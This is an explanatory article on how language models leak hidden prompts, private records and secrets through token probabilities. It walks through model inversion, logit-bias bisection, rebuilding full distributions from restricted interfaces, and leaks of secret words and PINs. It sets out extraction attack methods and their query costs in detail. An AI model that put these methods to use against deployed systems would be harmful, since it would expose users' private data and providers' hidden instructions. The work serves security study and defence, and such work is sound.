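# How Low-Probability Output Tokens Leak Information from Language Models

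## How a language model ranks its next words, and what users are shown

A large language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, which may contain more than a hundred thousand, and the surrounding software picks one. The user normally sees only the chosen token. The probabilities of the other tokens can still reveal information missing from the visible answer, such as instructions that came before the user's message, a private document in the model's input, or text from its training data. *Language Model Inversion* (Morris, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) showed that the probabilities from a single step are often enough to reconstruct much of a prompt that the user never saw.

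A leak of this kind is a side channel, an output that carries information its designer did not mean to send. The term comes from computer security, where it usually has a narrower sense. The *side channel* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) covers inferences from a program's running time or memory use, or from the power and electromagnetic emissions of its hardware. Language models leak information in this narrower sense too. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) estimates a model's internal state from electromagnetic traces. Token probabilities are a more unusual case, because some providers return them deliberately, as a documented feature. Customers who request them sometimes also learn something about the hidden input.

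### From context to probabilities

A model's context is the text it works from at a given step, and the user has often typed only a small part of it. Chat services generally put a system prompt first, a block of instructions that Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, describe as "silently prepended" to the user's words. One of their examples, the system prompt of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, is 1,700 words long. Applications may also add retrieved documents. Any of this added text that the user cannot see is a hidden prompt. The context also includes the model's own answer so far, so it grows by one token per step.

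The model computes a hidden state, a vector of D numbers, from the context. It then uses a large matrix, with a row of D numbers for every token in the vocabulary, to convert the hidden state into one raw score per token, called a logit. To get a token's logit, the model multiplies each number in that token's row by the corresponding number in the hidden state and adds up the products. In Llama-3.2-1B, the small Meta model in *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs*, 2,048 numbers become 128,256 logits. Llama 3.1 405B is several hundred times larger and has a vocabulary of about the same size, but its hidden state has only 16,384 numbers, according to *Transformers*, another chapter of Jurafsky and Martin's textbook.

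The model computes every logit from the same hidden state, which depends on the whole context, including the hidden prompt. A secret anywhere in the context can therefore slightly change the score of any token. *LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs* (Bhardwaj, Kaya and colleagues, 2026) shows that this effect persists even when the model is answering an unrelated request.

Logits can take any value, positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to one:

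pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The exponential of any number is positive, so every token gets some probability, even if it would be absurd as the next word. *On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators* (2022) traces the long tail of unrealistic continuations to this property. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, as Chen and Gong (2026) note in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*. In exact arithmetic, the probabilities therefore determine the differences between logits but not their overall level.

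Take an invented case, close to one that Zhou, Zhang and Zhang (2025), in *Exploiting the Shadows*, tested on real models. A medical assistant has a patient's record in its hidden prompt, and the record begins with the name Maria. A user asks for the record word for word. The model scores the first token of its answer as follows:

| Rank | Token | Logit | Probability | Logprob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
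| 1 | Sorry | 12.00 | 0.900 | −0.11 |
| 2 | I | 9.11 | 0.050 | −3.00 |
| 3 | Maria | 8.19 | 0.020 | −3.91 |
| 4 | Please | 7.91 | 0.015 | −4.20 |
| 5 | Sure | 6.81 | 0.005 | −5.30 |
| 6 and below | about 128,000 others | lower | 0.010 in total | lower |

The exponential of 12.00 is about 163,000, the exponential of 8.19 is about 3,600, and the exponentials for the whole vocabulary add up to about 181,000. Dividing each exponential by this sum gives probabilities of 0.90 for "Sorry" and 0.02 for "Maria". The last column shows the logprob, the natural logarithm of the probability, which interfaces usually report. A logprob of 0 means a probability of 1, and the logprobs of successive tokens add up to the logprob of the whole passage. "Sorry" and "Maria" differ by 3.81 in logits and, apart from rounding, by the same amount in logprobs.

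The refusal ranks first because of suppression, meaning any training or instruction that moves an answer out of first place without removing the underlying information. The record is still in the context, and its first word ranks third.

### Choosing one token

Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. In the example, the answer opens with "Sorry" however often the user repeats the request, and the text doesn't show that "Maria" ranks two places lower. Greedy text tends to be generic and repetitive, and Jurafsky and Martin describe sampling as the more common method. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to its probability, so "Maria" opens about one answer in fifty. A user who asks once will probably get a refusal, but after thirty-five requests the chance of having seen the name at least once is slightly better than even.

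That first draw matters because the chosen token joins the context for the next step. Once "Maria" is in the answer, the rest of the record may become a very likely continuation. Suppose the model produces "Maria" with probability 0.02 and then copies each of the next nine tokens with probability 0.98. The probability of producing the record's first ten tokens is then about 0.017, so nearly all the protection in this example comes from the low probability of the first token.

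Most systems adjust the probabilities before they sample. The software divides every logit by a number T, called the temperature, before applying the softmax. At T = 0.5, the probability of "Maria" falls from 0.02 to about 0.0005 and that of "Sorry" rises to 0.996. As T approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding. Temperatures above 1 flatten the distribution. If the 128,000 tokens at the bottom of the table share their 0.01 evenly, a temperature of 2 raises their combined probability to 96%, and the answer becomes gibberish.

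Even at a temperature of 1 those tokens cause trouble. With a 1% chance at each step, an answer of 200 tokens has an 87% chance of containing at least one of them. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, blamed this "unreliable tail" for the incoherence of purely sampled text, and proposed to cut it off. There are two common ways to do so:

- **Top-k sampling** keeps the k most probable tokens, sets the rest to zero and rescales what remains. With k = 2, "Maria" can no longer appear as the first word. With k = 3 it survives at 0.021.
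- **Top-p sampling**, also called nucleus sampling, is Holtzman and colleagues' own method. It keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, so the set widens when many continuations are plausible and narrows when one dominates. With p = 0.9, "Sorry" meets the threshold by itself and the other four candidates disappear.

An adaptive cutoff like this can remove sensible words. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (2022) gives the example of the prompt "My name", after which the older model GPT-2 gives "is" a probability of 0.96. Top-p at 0.95 then excludes "was", which is also a sensible continuation. In the medical example, the same defect happens to keep the patient's name out of the text. This protection is limited because truncation only affects which token the software picks, and doesn't change the hidden state or the logits.

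### What an interface returns

Developers reach most commercial models through a programming interface, and some of these interfaces return logprobs with the text. In the medical example, a request for the top five logprobs would return "Sorry" as the answer, along with the first five rows of the table. From that one request, the user learns what sampling would show in about one of every fifty requests.

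In OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023), a tutorial the company has since archived, GPT-4o mini classified a headline about a tennis champion's debut with a symphony orchestra. The temperature was zero, so the model output its top choice, "Art". The returned probabilities were 97.23% for "Art" and 1.39% for "Sports".

A company that sorts articles automatically, as in that example, can use the numbers to set a confidence threshold and send the doubtful articles to a person. The tutorial also suggests using them for autocomplete, ranking several outputs, and checking whether a retrieved document holds enough information to answer a question. Google's *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* promotes the feature for much the same purposes. Zhou and colleagues also mention custom decoding, in which customers apply their own rule for choosing tokens in the hope of reducing fabricated answers. This requires the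 scores of the next most likely tokens. The numbers reflect the model's certainty, which can be misplaced. In OpenAI's tutorial, the model gave "True" a probability of 99.59% when asked whether an article gave enough information about a topic that it covered only in part.

How much a user can learn depends on the level of access. Morris and colleagues work with full distributions, partial distributions, text with a logit bias, and text alone. Another possibility is a model with open weights, which anyone can download and run.

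| Access | What the user gets | What it reveals about "Maria" |
|---|---|---|
| Full distribution | A probability for every token | Its exact probability, and everyone else's |
| Top-k logprobs | Text, plus the logprobs of the k leading tokens | A logprob of −3.91 if k is at least 3 |
| Text with logit bias | Text, after the user has raised or lowered the scores of chosen tokens | A bias just above 3.81 turns the greedy answer from "Sorry" into "Maria" |
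| Text only | Text | Nothing under greedy decoding; a rough frequency from many samples |
| Open weights | The model itself | Every score, for any context the user can supply |

The first two rows are forms of probability access, which returns some logprobs as well as text. *Beyond Indistinguishability* (Liu, Evans and Xiong, 2026) ranks such interfaces by m, the number of top-token probabilities that a provider returns, from zero for text-only access up to the whole vocabulary. The commercial interfaces it lists return between zero and twenty. This scale is useful but leaves out logit bias, and real interfaces can combine rows of the table. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) describes an OpenAI interface that combined logit bias, greedy decoding and the logprob of the top token. By querying it repeatedly, a user could work out the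 probabilities it did not return.

Open-weight models do not fit on the scale either, because a service that returns only text may still face an attacker with full probabilities. Someone who runs the model at home can read every score for any text they enter, but they cannot enter another company's hidden prompt without knowing it. The attacker whom Bhardwaj and colleagues imagine sees only the text that a deployed assistant produces, and guesses the secret. They try candidate secrets in the prompt on their own copy of the model and compare how probable each one makes the text they saw. This requires the model to be public and the attacker to know roughly what the prompt looks like.

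### Three meanings of "tail"

Discussions of these leaks use "tail" loosely for three different things, which require different access and different defences.

The lower ranks run from second place to a few dozen places down, and interfaces often show them. "Maria", at rank three, is one example. Zhou and colleagues describe the same situation in a model whose top candidates begin a refusal or repeat the user's instruction, while "The", several places down, begins a copy of the private documents. In such cases the leak is a readable word, and a short list of logprobs is enough to expose it.

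The deep tail is the rest of the vocabulary, tens of thousands of tokens that the software almost never samples. In the medical example, they average less than one chance in ten million each. Each probability means little on its own, but they all come from one hidden state, so they shift together when the context changes. Morris and colleagues found that much of the information about earlier text remains in these low-probability tokens. To use it, an attacker needs thousands of scores, either returned by an interface or reconstructed, and a program that has learned to interpret the pattern.

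A token can also give away a secret by appearing less often than it should, largely regardless of its rank. For example, the medical assistant's instructions might forbid any mention of Maria. If a user asks for ten common women's names, and "Maria" appears in four lists out of ten without the instruction but in none with it, the difference reveals the name. In *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026), researchers gave seven models a secret word to conceal and had them write stories. No story contained the word. For five of the models, guesses about which of two words was the secret behind a story were right 64 to 79% of the time. For GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, they were right only 42% and 45% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance, possibly because these models avoided words related to the secret. When GPT-5.4's secret was "bracket", the guesses were wrong every time, so reversing them would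 have identified the word.

An attacker can notice that a word is missing only if they know how often it should appear. The attacker in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) therefore starts with the public version of the model, using contexts they write themselves to learn how its answers vary with the secret. They then move to the deployment that holds the real secret.

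## How much the lower-ranked tokens reveal, and which ranks carry it

The medical assistant from the earlier example refuses to copy out its hidden record, but the record's first word, "Maria", still ranks third. Refusal training can leave the name that high because of what the training measures.

### Why suppression leaves traces

A common way to teach a model to refuse is to train it on requests paired with the refusal the developer wants. At each step the training software computes a loss, a number that gets smaller as the model's output gets closer to the target, and adjusts the model's weights to reduce it. The standard loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the target token. When the target is always "Sorry", the loss at the first step is

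L = −log p(Sorry)

When the correct token has a probability of 0.90, the loss is 0.105, however the model distributes the remaining 0.10 among the other tokens. The model could distribute it the same way for every patient, in which case the other scores would contain no information about the record. It could also give a fifth of it to the first word of whichever record the prompt contains, such as "Maria" for one patient and "Ahmed" for another. The loss is the same in both cases, so it doesn't force the lower-ranked scores to be independent of the secret.

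More training of the same kind doesn't change this. If it raises the probability of "Sorry" to 0.9999 and divides every other probability by 1,000, "Maria" falls to 0.00002 and its logprob drops from −3.91 to −10.82. A user who sees only sampled text would then find "Maria" in about one answer out of 50,000. But it still ranks third, and it is still a third more probable than "Please".

Training also pushes less on a token as the token becomes less likely. For any token other than the target, the derivative of the loss with respect to its logit equals the token's own probability. Training therefore pushes down on "Maria" with a strength of 0.02, and on an average token in the deep tail with a strength of less than one ten-millionth. This shows only that training doesn't have to remove the traces. It might still blur them by accident, because all tokens depend on the same weights and an update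 aimed at "Sorry" also shifts other scores.

There are also more general reasons to expect a model to retain information that its task doesn't need. *What do your logits know?* (Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues at Apple, 2026) points out that nothing guarantees the model will discard it. Under the information bottleneck principle, an ideal internal representation keeps only what the task needs, and some theorists have argued that neural networks approach this ideal during training. However, language models contain residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output, and these tend to hinder compression. A general-purpose model must also handle follow-up questions that nobody can foresee, so it is unclear which details it could safely discard.

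Telling a model to keep a secret doesn't remove the secret from its internal state. Bhardwaj and colleagues put a four-digit PIN in the system prompt of Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, and told the model not to reveal it. They then trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict a property from weighted sums of a model's internal numbers. After training on 90 PINs, the best probe identified the first digit of 30 unseen PINs 97.8% of the time. Accuracy averaged about 80% across all four positions, compared with 10% for guessing.

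A probe can find information that has no effect on the output, so the researchers also altered the model's internal numbers. When the prompt contained no PIN, inserting the trace of one into the middle layers made the output up to 80 percentage points easier to attribute to that PIN. Removing the trace of a real PIN made attribution up to 50 points harder. These were the largest effects, and the average over every layer and setting they tried was close to zero. The PIN does influence the output, but only through some parts of the network.

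### How many bits could leak

Mutual information measures how much an observation Z reveals about a secret S:

I(S; Z) = Σ p(s, z) log₂ [ p(s, z) / ( p(s) p(z) ) ]

The sum runs over every combination of secret and observation. The result, the mutual information in bits, equals the observer's uncertainty about the secret before the observation minus the average uncertainty after it. A PIN with 10,000 equally likely values has log₂ 10,000, or 13.3 bits, of uncertainty. An observation that always narrows it to 100 equally likely candidates reveals half of that, 6.6 bits. If the observation is independent of the secret, the mutual information is zero.

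A language model computes a hidden state from the context, logits from the hidden state, and output text from the logits. By the data-processing inequality, no step in this chain can add information about the context. The logits therefore can't contain more information about the context than the hidden state does, and the text can't contain more than the logits do.

This gives a ceiling for each level of access. The model in the experiments of Morris and colleagues, Llama-2 7B, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a hidden state of 4,096 numbers. With 16 bits for each number, the ceilings for a single step are:

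| What the user sees | Most it can reveal about the context |
|---|---|
| One token | 15 bits |
| The 20 most probable tokens with their logprobs | about 620 bits |
| All 32,000 logprobs | 65,536 bits |
| The hidden state | 65,536 bits |

Identifying one token out of 32,000 takes about 15 bits (log₂ 32,000). Each entry in a list of 20 therefore adds at most 15 bits for the token's identity and 16 for its logprob. The full list of logprobs takes up 512,000 bits of storage but carries at most 65,536 bits of information, because it is computed from a hidden state of that size. About 4,400 tokens could carry the same amount. Much of the list is therefore redundant, and *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* shows how to compress it without loss.

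These ceilings are far above what a typical step reveals. One token can encode an entire PIN, but if greedy decoding outputs "Sorry" for every PIN, that token reveals nothing about it. Mutual information also counts everything that an observer with unlimited data and computing power could extract. Real attackers and researchers' probes recover less, so although a successful probe proves that the information is there, a failed one may just have been too weak to find it.

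### From bits to queries

The medical example shows how much the level of access can matter. Suppose the patient's name is equally likely to be any of 1,000 names, so it carries about 10 bits, and nothing else in the first step depends on the patient. Greedy text then reveals nothing. A sampled first word reveals the name one time in fifty, or 0.2 bits on average. A list of the top five logprobs always contains the name, so it reveals all 10 bits.

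Kaneko and Baldwin, in *Bits Leaked per Query* (2025), built a framework that converts such figures into the number of queries an attacker needs. For K equally likely secrets, a tolerated error rate ε and independent replies that each leak I bits, one of their results is

N ≥ [ (1 − ε) log₂ K − 1 ] / I

With 1,000 names and a 1% error rate, the numerator is about 8.9, so the attacker needs at least 45 text samples or one logprobs request. One request is enough in this example, but the attacker needs 228 samples for a 99% chance of seeing the name. The formula gives a minimum, and a real attack can need several times more.

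Their main result is a simpler formula, N ≥ log₂(1/ε) / I, where N is the number of requests, ε is the error rate and I is the information in each reply. It does not hold in every case. For an error rate of one in a million, it gives two requests for logprobs, although a single request already shows the name with certainty. The formula works better as a scaling rule for faint, noisy clues. An attacker choosing between two possibilities can add up the evidence from each reply and stop when one is far enough ahead. If each reply carries half as much information, reaching the same lead takes about twice as many replies.

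Kaneko and Baldwin tested this rule on seven models, including GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-R1 and versions of OLMo 2 and Llama 4. The attacks tried to extract system prompts, break through safety training, or recover articles that the researchers had made a model unlearn. When the attacks adapted each request to the previous reply, the number of queries was close to inversely proportional to the estimated leakage for every model. They took about 1,000 queries with text alone, about 100 when the model also returned logits, and a few dozen with the model's full written reasoning. Attacks that only sent paraphrases did not follow the rule, because they ignored the replies. Lowering the temperature or the top-p threshold reduced the leakage and raised the number of queries.

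The tenfold reduction from logits is evidence that scores speed up attacks, but it doesn't show that the lowest-ranked tokens were responsible. One of the two adaptive methods compared the probabilities of words that begin an acceptance with those of words that begin a refusal. The other used only each reply's average score. Neither used the thousands of scores further down the ranking. The researchers also estimated leakage about whether an attack would succeed, which is at most one bit, rather than how many bits of the hidden text were revealed.

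### A changed word and its distant effects

In an early experiment in 2023, Morris and colleagues had GPT-4 replace one word near the beginning of each of 100 Wikipedia passages with a close synonym. They ran both versions of each passage through Llama-2 7B and compared the full probability distributions for the next token at increasing distances from the changed word. If the model kept no trace of earlier wording beyond what it needed, the two distributions should have become identical.

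The answer depended on how they measured the difference. The first measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard way to compare a distribution p with another distribution q:

KL(p‖q) = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

The first measure fell towards zero as the distance grew. For the second measure, they wrote each probability as a 16-bit number and counted the bits that differed. That count also fell but did not approach zero.

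KL divergence is insensitive to changes in rare tokens because it weights each token's change by the token's probability. For small changes, a token adds roughly half its probability times the square of its relative change. In the medical example, a 1% change in the probability of "Sorry" adds about 0.000045. The 128,000 or so tokens at the bottom of the table have a combined probability of 0.01. If every one of them rose or fell by 10%, together they would add about 0.00005, nearly the same as the 1% change in "Sorry". Someone who reads logprobs can easily see the 10% changes, because each one moves a logprob by about 0.1 whether the token is common or rare.

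Morris and colleagues conclude from this contrast that much of the information is in the deep tail, but the experiment supports a weaker conclusion. A bit count gives the last binary digit of a number the same weight as the first, so a tiny numerical change can keep the count above zero. A count above zero shows that the scores still differ, but not that anyone could work out from them which word had changed. Testing that requires a program that tries to recover the information from the scores.

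### What a yes-or-no answer reveals about a picture

Fedzechkina and colleagues ran such a test on three models that accept both images and text: Qwen3-VL-8B, LLaVA-7B and Llama-3.2-11B. They showed each model a picture, asked whether it contained a certain object, and told the model to reply in one word. The answer requires only one bit, but the picture contains many details the question doesn't ask about. Any of those details that a probe can recover from the scores is surplus information.

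The first set of pictures consisted of 2,400 computer-generated scenes from the CLEVR collection, each with three to ten cubes, spheres and cylinders in two sizes, two materials and eight colours. The researchers made extra copies with blur or other noise. They recorded the logits for the first word of each answer and trained linear probes to predict properties of the scene from them. They kept all versions of the test scenes, including the noisy copies, out of the training data.

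For Qwen3-VL, the results changed as follows when the probe could read more logits. The first results column is the accuracy for the colour of the target (the object in the question), and the second is the average error in the number of other objects in the scene.

| Logits available to the probe | Target colour, accuracy | Other objects, average error |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.12 | 2.00 |
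| 2 ("Yes" and "No") | 0.14 | 1.78 |
| 10 to 13 (all spellings of yes and no) | 0.36 | 1.67 |
| One per layer of the model (30 to 40) | 0.84 | 1.51 |
| Two per layer | 0.85 | 1.27 |
| Five per layer | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| Fifteen per layer (500 to 600) | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| For comparison: the best hidden state | 0.85 | 0.60 |

The two logits that decide the answer reveal almost nothing about the colour. With 30 to 40 logits, the probe is nearly as accurate as one that reads the model's hidden state directly, and adding more logits helps little. The other two models show a similar pattern, although Llama-3.2's accuracy rises more slowly, from 0.60 with one logit per layer to 0.75 with two.

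The wording of the questions explains part of the colour result. Many questions named the colour, as in "yellow sphere", so a probe could succeed by picking up that wording. Probes did better on properties the question mentioned, but they also recovered the others well above chance. After a question about a blue cylinder, for example, the scores contained clues to its size and material.

Background details behave differently from the target's colour. The error in the number of other objects keeps falling as the probe reads more logits, up to 500 or 600, but never gets as low as the error from the hidden state. The researchers also tested the colours, shapes, sizes and materials of the other objects. For Qwen3-VL, the probe predicted two of these four properties no better than chance however many logits it read, although the hidden state contained some information about both.

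The researchers repeated the test with ordinary photographs from MSCOCO. In the case closest to a privacy problem, a probe had to detect whether a person was in the picture when the question was about something else. About half the photographs contained a person, so guessing gives an accuracy of 0.50, and the two main logits did no better. With two logits per layer, accuracy was between 0.73 and 0.84, depending on the model. With ten to thirteen per layer, several hundred in all, it was 0.90 to 0.92, close to the 0.93 or 0.94 from the hidden state.

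These results don't translate directly into ranks, because the researchers used the same "top" logits for every question. For each set size k, they chose the k tokens whose logits reached the highest values anywhere in the training data. A token in the set may therefore rank near the top for one picture and thousands of places down for another. A commercial interface instead returns the 20 tokens that rank highest for the particular question.

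To imitate such an interface, the researchers replaced every logit outside the top 20 for each question with the lowest visible value. Accuracy at identifying the target's colour from Qwen3-VL fell from about 0.85 to between 0.37 and 0.48, which is still three to four times better than chance. Accuracy at detecting a person in the photographs fell to between 0.52 and 0.62, where guessing gives 0.50. Relative to guessing, the top 20 logits therefore revealed less about the person than about the target's colour.

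An attacker would first need to train the probe on known pictures and the scores they produce. Accuracy levelled off after about 5,000 such queries, but 100 were enough to do better than chance, even with 20 visible logits. Fedzechkina and colleagues add that users without access to scores could estimate them by asking the same question many times. This is realistic for the leading tokens but not for a token with a probability of one in ten million, which would appear about once in ten million answers.

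The study also compared the final logits with the tuned lens, which converts the hidden state at each layer into token scores and so shows how the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" change from layer to layer. The tuned lens gives two scores per layer, so the matching set of final logits has twice as many logits as the model has layers. For Qwen3-VL, the final logits predicted the target's colour better (0.85 against 0.62), while the tuned lens scores predicted the number of other objects slightly better. Only someone who runs the model can use the tuned lens, but ordinary customers may have access to final logits.

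The researchers tested only three fairly small models, none of which had been told to hide anything. Their results show how much surplus information the scores contain without suppression. The PIN experiments of Bhardwaj and colleagues are more direct evidence for secrets that a model should protect.

### Is the deep tail special?

Morris and colleagues tested whether low-probability tokens hold most of the information about a hidden prompt. They used an inverter, a second language model they had trained to reconstruct the prompt from the full list of next-token probabilities. In separate tests, they kept the probabilities of the most likely tokens, the least likely tokens, or a random selection, and replaced the rest of the 32,000 probabilities with an average value.

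The inverter relied more on the likely tokens. The least likely tokens were only slightly more useful than the same number picked at random. Whether the researchers restored the most likely tokens, the least likely or a random selection, reconstruction remained poor until they had restored almost the whole distribution. So the inverter needed the tail, even though the information wasn't concentrated in its deepest part.

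The altered lists may simply have confused the inverter, which had learned from complete ones. To avoid this problem, the researchers ran a second experiment in which they trained a separate, smaller inverter for each list length k, on prompts of at most 16 tokens, and gave it only the k highest probabilities. They scored the results with BLEU, which measures how much the word sequences in two texts overlap, on a scale from 0 to 100.

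| Probabilities given to the inverter | BLEU |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6 |
| 10 | 4.6 |
| 100 | 8.0 |
| 1,000 | 21.4 |
| 10,000 | 30.7 |
| 32,000 (all) | 38.5 |

The 1,000 most likely tokens hold 98% of the probability on average, and the other 31,000 almost never appear in an answer. Yet an inverter given only the top 1,000 probabilities scores about 45% lower than one given all of them. Numerical precision mattered much less, as storing the probabilities with 32 bits instead of 16 raised the score by only about one point.

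The upper ranks, however, contribute much more per token. Going from 10 to 1,000 probabilities adds 990 numbers and 16.8 points, while going from 1,000 to 32,000 adds 31,000 numbers and 17.1 points. By this rough measure, a token in the first group contributes about thirty times as much as one in the second, and the deep tail matters because it contains so many tokens.

For this task, the top ten probabilities were no better than the top one alone, although in the medical example a list of five reveals the name. The results differ because the medical assistant was close to outputting the name, while the inverter had to reconstruct prompts that the model was not about to repeat.

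Even so, the inverter probably needs nearly the whole distribution more because of its own limits than because of where the information is. Every logit is a weighted sum of the same hidden numbers. With exact arithmetic and knowledge of the weights, an attacker could calculate a hidden state of 4,096 numbers from 4,097 suitably varied probabilities, whatever their ranks, and then calculate all the other probabilities. By this reasoning, and ignoring rounding errors, the 10,000 highest probabilities already contained all the information in the full list. The inverter still gained almost eight points from the remaining 22,000, most likely because repeating the information made the pattern easier to learn.

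## Rebuilding hidden probabilities from a restricted interface

The inverter that Morris and colleagues trained needed nearly the whole list of next-token probabilities, but few interfaces return it. A user can still rebuild the list by sending many requests and combining what the interface returns. This can take from about a thousand requests to more than a billion, depending on the available settings and what the user knows about the model.

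### Counting samples

A user with text-only access can estimate a token's probability by repeating a request and counting how often the token appears. A token with probability p appears on average once in 1/p draws, or once in 50 for "Maria". The user can't infer much about p from a single appearance. To estimate p with a typical error of 10% of its value, the user needs about 100/p draws, or roughly 5,000 for "Maria".

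Repeated sampling is impractical for tokens in the deep tail. In the medical example, an average token there appears once in 13 million draws, and estimating its probability to within 10% takes 1.3 billion draws. Raising the temperature to 2 would make it appear about once in 130,000 draws, and the user could then correct for the known temperature. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka et al., 2024) mentions temperature and top-k settings as possible leaks of this kind. However, if the provider truncates the distribution before sampling, tokens below the cutoff never appear.

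### Finding the gap with logit bias

Logit bias lets a user recover hidden probabilities with far fewer queries. The user asks for greedy decoding and adds a bias to one token. If the bias exceeds the gap between that token's logit and the highest logit, the model outputs that token. Otherwise the output stays the same. The smallest bias that changes the output therefore equals the gap.

Morris and colleagues find this value by bisection, which halves the range of possible values with each request. Suppose the user knows that the gap for "Maria" is between 0 and 32. A bias of 16 produces "Maria", and so do 8 and 4. Biases of 2, 3, 3.5 and 3.75 all produce "Sorry", and 3.875 produces "Maria" again. After eight requests the user knows that the gap lies between 3.75 and 3.875 (the true value is 3.81). In general,

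requests per token = log₂(range / precision)

A range of 32 and a precision of 0.001 give log₂(32/0.001) ≈ 14.97, so fifteen requests are enough to fix the ratio between the two probabilities to within 0.1%. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, has a vocabulary of 100,277 tokens, so measuring all of them takes about 1.5 million requests. Negating each gap and applying the softmax then gives every token's probability. If the interface also reports the top token's logprob, the user can instead subtract each gap from it to get that token's logprob.

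Each bisection request has two possible outcomes, so it reveals at most one bit. Carlini and colleagues got more information from each request by biasing many tokens at once. OpenAI's interface accepted biases for up to 300 tokens, and a reply that singles out one of 300 tokens can carry 8.2 bits. Their best method needed 3.7 requests per token and recovered the logits to about 18 bits of precision. The theoretical minimum they calculated for any method of this type was only about one request per token lower.

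An interface that combines logit bias with logprobs makes the search unnecessary. If it returns five logprobs, the user can add a large bias to four chosen tokens so that they appear in the list with the token that was originally most likely. Correcting for the bias then gives the gap between each of the four and that token, all from one request. Covering the whole vocabulary this way takes about 25,000 requests.

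An attacker can recover hidden probabilities even when the interface severely limits the bias. Carlini and colleagues considered an interface that returns only the top token's logprob and allows only one bias, −1. Applying it to "Maria" makes every other token slightly more probable, because the probabilities must add up to one. "Sorry" rises from 0.900 to 0.9115, which implies that "Maria" had a probability of 0.02. This method is less precise, because a token with a probability of one in ten million changes the probability of "Sorry" by less than one part in ten million. In their tests, it recovered about 6 bits per logit.

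All these methods assume that the model's scores stay the same across repeated requests, which isn't always true. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, found that OpenAI's interface gave varying outputs for the same request, perhaps because copies of the model ran on different hardware. They treated the outputs as coming from a small set of slightly different distributions and used the difference between two unbiased logprobs to tell which one had produced each reply. They estimated that, with four versions, recovering a full distribution would take about 133,000 requests instead of 25,000.

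### Why a few thousand scores determine the rest

The theoretical minimum of Carlini and colleagues assumes that every logit varies independently. In a language model this is far from true, because all the logits come from one hidden state, h. If W is the output layer (the matrix that converts h into logits) and wᵢ is its row for token i, the logits are Wh and the logit of token i is wᵢ · h. Comparing token i with a reference token r gives

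log(pᵢ / pᵣ) = (wᵢ − wᵣ) · h

The softmax divides both probabilities by the same sum, which cancels out in their ratio. The left side is the difference between two logprobs, and the right side is linear in h. Comparing D tokens with one reference token therefore gives D linear equations in the D unknown entries of h. If no equation can be derived from the others, they have exactly one solution. Once h is known, the same formula gives the log-ratio for every other token, so the logprobs of D + 1 suitable tokens determine all the rest.

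This limit is called the softmax bottleneck. A list of V logits is a point in a space of V dimensions, but all the points that the model can reach lie in a flat subspace of at most D dimensions. *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017) treated this as a problem of quality, because if D is too small, the model can't express the true distribution of the next word in some contexts. It became clear later that the limit is also useful for rebuilding hidden probabilities.

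A toy model with D = 2 and five tokens shows how the reconstruction works. Suppose the context produces the hidden state h = (2, 1).

| Token | Row of W | Logit | Probability | Logprob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | 5 | 0.7037 | −0.351 |
| B | (1, 2) | 4 | 0.2589 | −1.351 |
| C | (1, 0) | 2 | 0.0350 | −3.351 |
| D | (−1, 1) | −1 | 0.0017 | −6.351 |
| E | (0, −2) | −2 | 0.0006 | −7.351 |

A user who knows the rows sees only the logprobs of A, B and C. A's logprob is 3 above C's, and subtracting their rows gives h₁ + h₂ = 3. B's is 2 above C's, which gives 2h₂ = 2. The hidden state is therefore (2, 1), so the logits of D and E are −1 and −2, which are 3 and 4 below C's. The user can subtract these gaps from C's logprob to get both missing logprobs. Sampling would take about 1,600 draws on average to produce E once.

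If the rows of the three tokens lay on one straight line, the two equations would carry the same information and leave h undetermined. If the rows lay almost on a line, small measurement errors would cause large errors in the result. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* reports that this problem occurred with real models, and that D + 100 randomly chosen tokens gave better results than the first D in the vocabulary.

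### Learning the geometry first

The rows of W are public for an open-weight model but not for a commercial one. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta showed that a user can instead collect D complete outputs from different prompts. If these outputs are linearly independent, every later output is a weighted combination of them.

In the toy model, suppose the user has already measured two complete outputs, from contexts with hidden states (1, 1) and (1, −1). The user doesn't know these hidden states, only how far each token is above or below C:

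| Token | First earlier output | Second earlier output | New output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 3 (measured) |
| B | 2 | −2 | 2 (measured) |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | −1 | −3 | −3 (calculated) |
| E | −3 | 1 | −4 (calculated) |

The only mixture that fits the measured values for A and B is 1.5 times the first earlier output plus 0.5 times the second. Applying the same weights to D and E gives −3 and −4, as before.

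Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta estimate that GPT-3.5 Turbo's hidden size is at most about 4,600, so the user needs the probabilities of about 4,600 tokens instead of all 100,277.

| What the interface allows | Requests per token | Whole vocabulary | 4,600 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit bias, one token at a time | 15 | 1.5 million | 69,000 |
| Logit bias, up to 300 tokens at a time | 3.7 | 370,000 | 17,000 |
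| Logit bias and the top five logprobs | 0.25 | 25,000 | 1,150 |

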